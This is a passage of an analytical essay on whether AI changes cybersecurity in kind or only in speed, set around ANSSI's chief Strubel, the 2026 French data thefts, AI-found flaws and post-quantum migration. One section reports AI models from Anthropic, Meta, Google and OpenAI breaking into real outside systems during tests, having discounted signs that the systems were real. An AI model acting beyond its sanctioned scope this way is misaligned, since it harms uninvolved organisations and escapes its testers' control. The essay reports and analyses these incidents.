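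The other case concerned a Fortinet firewall. A flaw let attackers bypass the login to its administration page, and at one French organisation they then restricted the real administrators' rights and locked them out. The flaw had been public for months. Attackers could exploit it only if they could reach the page, which does not need to be accessible from the internet. When CERT-FR warned the owners of affected equipment, it found more than 3,700 exposed pages in France. An organisation that had kept its page on an internal network would still have had the flaw, but it would have had much more time to fix it.

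Tolerance consists largely of familiar measures: hiding what outsiders don't need to see, separating networks so that an intruder can't move freely, and keeping backups. It also means choosing what to patch first, and ANSSI recommends ranking vulnerabilities by severity and by the importance of the affected machine. This saves a lot of work because attackers never use the great majority of flaws.

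Strubel's remedy has limits. At the end of 2025, more than 6,200 systems in France were still open to the main vulnerabilities that attackers had been using since 2023 and 2024. Their owners had not managed to install patches in a year or two, and rebuilding a network is harder. AI may also weaken the inner defences. Campus Cyber thought Mythos stood out for its ability to link ordinary pieces of information into a complete route through a system. Separated networks slow down human intruders partly because such a route is tedious to work out, and that tedium would not hinder an AI.

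### Alarm and calm after Mythos

In a note published the same month as the hearing, Campus Cyber was far more alarmed than Strubel. It predicted a mass discovery of zero-days, possibly within three to six months, as AI finds old flaws in widely used software. Software makers might not produce fixes fast enough, and IT departments might not manage to install them. Campus Cyber expected a lasting rise in successful attacks, including on critical systems, and openly available models as strong as Mythos by the end of 2026. It called the arrival of AI in cybersecurity a "complete break", more immediate than the one from quantum computing, which was the reverse of what Strubel had said in May 2025.

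The French AI and Digital Council was calmer. Its note, *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), appeared in English in June, though its latest dated source is from 17 April. It argues that AI helps attackers and defenders alike, and that nobody can yet say who will gain more. The Council suspects a sales technique, recalling that in 2019 OpenAI declared its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release, then published it some months later. It also quotes the British institute's finding that Mythos could exploit systems "with weak security posture", and takes this as an argument for updates and strict access controls.

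Strubel's position is close to the council's, and the evidence available in May supported both well. Campus Cyber's contributors included people who work in security testing and consulting, fields that stand to gain from alarm, yet it admitted that attacks attributed to AI were still marginal among the incidents observed. The basic measures were also worth taking whether or not Mythos was as capable as claimed.

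But incident counts only cover past attacks. Campus Cyber based its case on how fast the models were improving and how long organisations need to prepare. Organisations that wait for AI to show up in ANSSI's annual totals will start too late. Campus Cyber's most useful proposal is a drill lasting two or three hours, in which managers deal with about twenty simultaneous zero-days in a critical application. The council, though calm, also admitted that the pace of discovery and correction could become "entirely unmanageable with current methods". It also explained how fixes can help attackers. With AI, attackers can more quickly compare the old and new versions of a program, see what the maker repaired, and then attack everyone who has not yet updated.

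Both notes criticised France's reliance on others to judge how good Mythos was. The council counted 40 organisations with access, almost all of them American, and wanted INESIA to become the centre of a European network for testing models. Strubel also worried about dependence, and in his editorial for the agency's 2025 activity report he listed the risk of being cut off from technology alongside the growing number of vulnerabilities (ANSSI). His interview for Clubic's *Chiffrement vs Police* (2026), published on 28 June, covered American export restrictions on Anthropic, among other subjects.

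The dispute over whether AI is a "break" is partly about vocabulary. Strubel, Campus Cyber and the council all expected attackers to keep exploiting the same kinds of flaws, only faster. They differed mainly over timing, with Strubel speaking of the coming years and Campus Cyber of the coming months. The IMF's partial figures for 2026 suggest that the shorter estimate was the safer one to plan for.

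## Autumn 2026: AI as a force multiplier, a defensive tool and a test for cryptography

In the summer of 2026, attackers stole data from several of France's largest administrations. ANSSI called the summer "horrible", as Clapaud reported in *UECC 2026* (2026).

The best documented theft was from the tax administration, the DGFiP. On 12 August a hacker or group called Zerobytes announced it on a forum, and the next morning published details of the stolen data, which concerned almost 353,000 individuals and 252,000 professionals. The Prime Minister asked ANSSI for an in-depth audit. According to ANSSI's *Rapport d'incident* (2026), the intruder took the data seven weeks before the announcement, after spending several weeks exploring the DGFiP's applications. The intruder used the logins of several dozen tax officials, which spyware had probably captured over three months.

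The accounts lacked two-factor authentication, as Boero noted in *Piratage de la DGFiP* (2026). Nobody acted on several warning signs, according to Baba Aissa (2026) in *Des mots de passe volés ont suffi, et personne n'a rien vu*. In May, Strubel had listed missing two-factor authentication among the state's main weak points. He had also held up the ministries' shared network as a model. Some of the intruder's exploration started from that network, though even a well-built shared network can let in anyone with a valid password.

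A break-in at the education ministry on the night of 25 July affected every regional education authority. French internet entrepreneur Krim (2026) reports in *Après les piratages de la DGFiP et de l'Éducation nationale* that Zerobytes later put 346 million lines of data online and claimed that they covered about 1.2 million pupils. Two further leaks hit the tax administration. In one, Zerobytes claimed about 2 million accounts, while the ministry counted at most 433,485 individuals and about a thousand professionals.

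None of this required AI. ANSSI puts the tax theft down to stolen passwords and missed signals, and Krim does not attribute any of the attacks to AI. The intruders may have used it, perhaps to sort through the data, and such use would leave few traces. But the summer's attacks reveal much more about weak ordinary defences than about AI.

### The speech in Monaco

On 7 October Strubel spoke at the opening of the Assises de la cybersécurité, an annual Monaco gathering of security chiefs and their suppliers. The organisers wanted participants to treat AI and quantum computing as tools for change rather than threats, according to Brodie's *Cybersecurity chiefs descend on Monaco as 26th Assises opens with a call* (2026).

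Strubel was less optimistic, saying at the event that AI complicates his agency's task. He called it "a force multiplier" that will not "make impossible attacks possible". The wording is second-hand, as it comes from Le Fil IA's *Comment les agents IA bouleversent la cybersécurité, défensive et offensive* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article by the French news site Next. But it fits what he told deputies in May, when he described AI as an acceleration.

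In December, an executive at Glimps, a French company that sells threat-detection software, took up Strubel's point and went further, saying that with AI, attacks that often failed now succeed almost every time (Le Fil IA's *Le dirigeant de Glimps juge que l'IA rend les cyberattaques quasi certaines* (2026)). This is a very different prediction from the original claim. The summary of the interview presents it as Strubel's own finding in Monaco, but the quotes from him include nothing about success rates, so it is unclear whether he said it.

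Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 break-ins a month and 2% succeed, leaving 20 victims. If AI lets them attempt 10,000 at the same success rate, there are 200 victims, and a defence that halves the success rate spares 100 of them. If AI instead makes nearly every attempt succeed, the original 1,000 attempts produce almost 1,000 victims, and prevention is nearly useless. Strubel's description of AI as a "multiplier" is compatible with the first case, while the second would undermine his advice to concentrate on basic precautions.

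### What would prove Strubel wrong

Whether Strubel's claim is true depends on who is supposed to find the attack impossible. It is false for beginners, as he practically conceded in 2025 when he told deputies that AI lets inexperienced people do what once took expertise.

If it means the best human attackers, with plenty of time and money, only an extraordinary event could refute it. For example, an AI might break an encryption method that no human specialist could break, or it might break into thousands of organisations within minutes, by a different route in each. No government could recruit enough skilled hackers to do the latter.

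Experts could also carry out many attacks that nobody would pay for, such as weeks of tailored work to get into a village town hall's systems. Cheap AI may make these attacks worthwhile, which would put such targets at greater risk even if AI made no new kinds of attack possible.

The events of 2026 mostly fall short of the extraordinary kind. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed a similar intrusion, and The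 Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that Google did too. Boero's *Le scénario catastrophe d'une IA qui pirate un pays entier* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, got into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

These intrusions do not refute Strubel, since human hackers break into companies every day. But his description of AI as a force multiplier does not fully cover them, because a force multiplier strengthens an attacker, and nobody had decided to attack these companies. The intrusions also make ANSSI's February assessment out of date, since the agency had not yet identified an AI system able to carry out a whole attack alone.

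The flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, are a harder case for him. On 21 October its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Skilled people could in principle have found both, but evidently had not. News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily restricted access to their sites. Five days after the fixes, attackers had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026). This is some evidence against the Glimps version, since a serious flaw in very common software did not lead straight to near-certain success for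 attackers.

Criminals and states were deliberately using agents. Microsoft found several groups using Artex, an agent-driven penetration testing tool, to explore networks, attack passwords and search for vulnerabilities. In some intrusions they gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the victim. They reportedly also used it against the European Commission, which suffered an attack confirmed on 19 November (Le Monde Informatique's *Artex* (2026)). A good human team might sometimes gain access as quickly, but could not do so against a hundred victims at once.

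### Those who go further

Some experts think Strubel's formula understates the change. A year before his speech, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) wrote in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that agents were already hacking computers on their own, "at computer speeds and scale", and warned that they could tip the balance completely towards attackers unless defenders develop new ways of using AI. The experts Boero consulted about an AI hacking a whole country were also worried, and the headline of Boero's article quotes the view that technically nothing prevents it.

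Alex Stamos, who teaches at Stanford and heads security at the AI coding company Cognition, described October 2026 as a continuous wave of break-ins. He said attackers hacked the AI services supplier Fireworks, stole keys that got them into the coding tool Cursor, and then sent a malicious plug-in to about 5,000 companies. He considers the security industry largely overwhelmed (Le Fil IA's *L'IA a bouleversé la cybersécurité* (2026), an automated summary of a podcast by The Verge).

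In Strubel's defence, no link in that chain is new. Attackers stole keys and abused trusted suppliers long before language models existed, and companies can still limit what a single key gives access to. Claessens (2026), in *Les hackers passent un cap et commencent à laisser des agents IA*, likewise found that delegating work to agents could greatly speed up attacks without fundamentally changing their techniques. In December, Marchive (2026), in *La vague de l’AI agentique offensive s’étend*, reported that attacks with tools such as Artex had spread from Asia since September, but called the situation "not desperate".

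Strubel is probably right about the kind of attack, but his reply is less reassuring than it seems because Stamos's main point is about volume. A tenfold increase in attacks would overwhelm an agency as small as ANSSI even if none of them used a new technique. If Stamos's account is right, one supplier's failure exposed 5,000 companies. This resembles the "monoculture" Strubel warned of in May, although the common weakness was a shared tool rather than a flaw in a model.

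General Patrick Touak, who heads the interior ministry's cyber command, told the Monaco audience that he was astonished at how quickly AI had multiplied attacks (Le Fil IA). Prime Minister Lecornu used terms close to Strubel's when he presented a new security plan on 19 November, saying that AI accelerates attacks, increases their number and gives attackers leverage (press conference transcript, *Cybersécurité*, info.gouv.fr, 2026). He also attributed a recent attack on refrigeration plants to Iran and described sabotage as a growing danger alongside data theft.

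### What AI can do for the defence

Strubel has said much less about how AI can help defenders. In 2023 and 2025 he did little more than tell deputies that it could help detect attacks and would serve both attackers and defenders. ANSSI hopes that AI will automate part of defenders' work, but advises against using it for critical actions.

Detection software learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alert when something differs from it. A tax official's account that suddenly copies hundreds of thousands of files should stand out. But attacks are rare, so even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a ministry's systems record a million actions a day, ten of them by an intruder. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand would raise about 1,000 false alarms along with nine correct alerts.

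A second AI tool could read these alerts and discard the harmless ones. If it removes 95% of the false alarms and mistakenly discards one real alert, people have to check 58 alerts, eight of them real, instead of 1,009. That greatly reduces their work, but someone still has to check the discarded alerts from time to time for signs of real attacks. An intruder may also learn to behave in ways that the tool ignores.

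Such tools could have helped the tax administration detect the theft of its data over the summer. It had cut off compromised accounts in June and July but had not noticed that data was being extracted. At the education ministry, the intruders boasted that it had detected them without cutting them off (Krim), a problem that an extra alert would not have solved.

Letting AI cut off suspected attackers automatically would be faster, but mistakes would disrupt legitimate work. When the education ministry tightened security in August, some head teachers could not contact their staff or pay bills ten days before the start of term. Users would soon stop trusting an AI that caused this kind of disruption every time it mistook a busy morning for an attack. It makes more sense to let the software isolate one laptop and have a human decide whether to cut off a whole network.

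Cost is another limit. Le Fil IA notes that defensive AI is expensive, which favours attackers and leaves small organisations behind, but it does not attribute this point to Strubel. Attackers pay for AI too, but they can choose the victims that are cheapest to attack.

### Finding flaws faster, and fixing them

The PHP audits are a good example of AI helping defenders, because researchers found the flaws and reported them before any known attack. But users are protected only once the software's maker has written a fix and they have installed it.

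If an AI audit finds 300 flaws a month in an organisation's code and its programmers can repair 100, 2,400 known flaws remain open after a year. They existed before the audit, so knowing about them is still useful, especially if the programmers start with the worst. But attackers with a similar model can find many of the same flaws, and an intruder who steals the list can learn them without searching.

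Once a flaw is published, a second race begins, to install the fix before attackers exploit the flaw. The time between publication and the first confirmed exploitation is nearly 70 times shorter in 2026 than in 2018, according to Saillofest. At that rate, an organisation that had 70 days to install a fix in 2018 would have about one day now. If it has always taken a week, it would have finished 63 days early in 2018 and would finish six days late today. Once inside, criminals can spread through a network in less than 30 minutes, which leaves little time to make up for the delay.

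AI can also write fixes, which might restore some of the balance. Someone must still test that a fix works and breaks nothing else, and under the state's new programming rules a human must approve it. Old equipment may have no fix.

Patching therefore depends partly on budgets. Lecornu admitted that for years officials were more tempted to spend money on new applications than on protection. From 2027, each ministry must devote 5% of its digital budget to cybersecurity, up from about 1% in 2026 (Krim). A ministry that has left known flaws unpatched for months may gain more from that money than from a better tool for finding flaws.

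### The December papers on encryption

Cryptography is the clearest example of a field where AI could enable attacks that are now impossible. A new mathematical idea might break a sound encryption method, while hiring more hackers would not help.

On 1 December 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which are regular grids of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems, such as finding the grid point closest to a given position, seem to be extremely hard, even for a quantum computer. Cryptographers have therefore based new encryption methods on these problems. The methods are part of post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to replace methods that a large quantum computer could break.

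ANSSI published its opinion on these and other recent results on 4 December. At the time, the American intelligence agency NSA and large technology companies were publicly warning about the future of internet encryption, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA et cryptographie* (2026). The opinion is the agency's and does not quote Strubel.

The papers concern methods based on structured and unstructured lattices. Three American standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA and FN-DSA for digital signatures, use structured lattices. These are grids with an additional pattern that makes keys smaller and calculations faster but might also help an attacker. FrodoKEM, another method for exchanging keys, uses unstructured lattices, which lack that pattern. Anthropic's results include a new quantum attack relevant to structured lattices, and its work on unstructured lattices strengthened confidence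 in FrodoKEM.

ANSSI calls the attack "galactic", a term for methods that work in theory but only at a scale beyond any practical use. It would take more than 2^1000 quantum operations, whereas the agency puts the number of electrons in the universe at 2^256. If every one of those electrons were a computer that performed 2^60 operations a second, about a billion billion, the attack would still take 2^684 seconds. The universe is less than 2^59 seconds old. Previously known attacks need far less computation, and they do not break the standards either.

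So Strubel's claim still holds, but ANSSI does not treat the matter as closed. The approach is new and could lead to better attacks. The agency thinks it likely that some of the cryptographic methods that now protect digital life will weaken, whether through quantum computers, better AI, academic research or a combination. According to TheGreenBow's *Crypto post quantique* (2025), Strubel said in late 2024 that quantum computing, if it arrived, would be the first real technological revolution in cybersecurity. In 2025 he contrasted it with AI's gradual evolution. AI that produces new mathematics may make that distinction less clear.

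### Why move by 2030

ANSSI is recommending post-quantum methods more urgently even though someone has just found a new line of attack on them. It advises hybrid encryption, which combines an established method with a post-quantum one so that an attacker has to break both. If the lattice method fails, the data is still as safe as it is today, and if a quantum computer breaks the established method, the lattice method still protects the data. The agency also wants standards based on different mathematical problems, the strongest available settings, and the ability to replace one method with another during a system's lifetime.

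The migration is urgent because some secrets must last for years, and a spy can copy encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. TheGreenBow (2026), a company that sells encryption products, quotes Strubel as saying of this danger that "it is no longer theoretical". If a ministry finishes its migration at the end of 2030, and a message it sent under the old method that December must stay secret for ten years, the old method has to hold until the end of 2040. Each year of delay adds a year to that. ANSSI's *Post-quantum cryptography (PQC)* expects the whole transition to take over a decade, so waiting for a practical attack would mean starting much too late.

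The December date covers something different from the 2035 date in Strubel's June interview with Clubic, though it can look stricter. The goal of full compliance by 2035 was the journalist's wording, in the introduction to the interview. A European roadmap, summarised by Campus Cyber, sets deadlines of 2030 for critical systems and 2035 for those at medium or low risk.

| Date | What should happen |
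|---|---|
| End of 2026 | EU countries have national plans and begin with high-risk uses |
| 2027 | ANSSI makes protection against quantum attacks a condition for qualifying the most critical products |
| 2028 | ANSSI extends this condition to other products |
| End of 2030 | Sensitive systems in France have migrated, as have critical systems across the EU |
| End of 2035 | Medium-risk and low-risk systems in the EU have migrated |

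Samih Souissi, ANSSI's chief of staff, had announced in June that the agency would stop certifying products without quantum-resistant encryption from 2027, and that businesses should buy only quantum-safe products by 2030 (Schneier (2026), in *France to Stop Certifying Non-Quantum-Safe Encryption*). The December opinion refers to "qualification", ANSSI's formal recommendation of a product, which is separate from certification, so the 2028 date does not necessarily mean the agency has softened its position. Buyers have less time than the 2030 deadline suggests, because much of the equipment they order in 2027 will still be in use in 2030.
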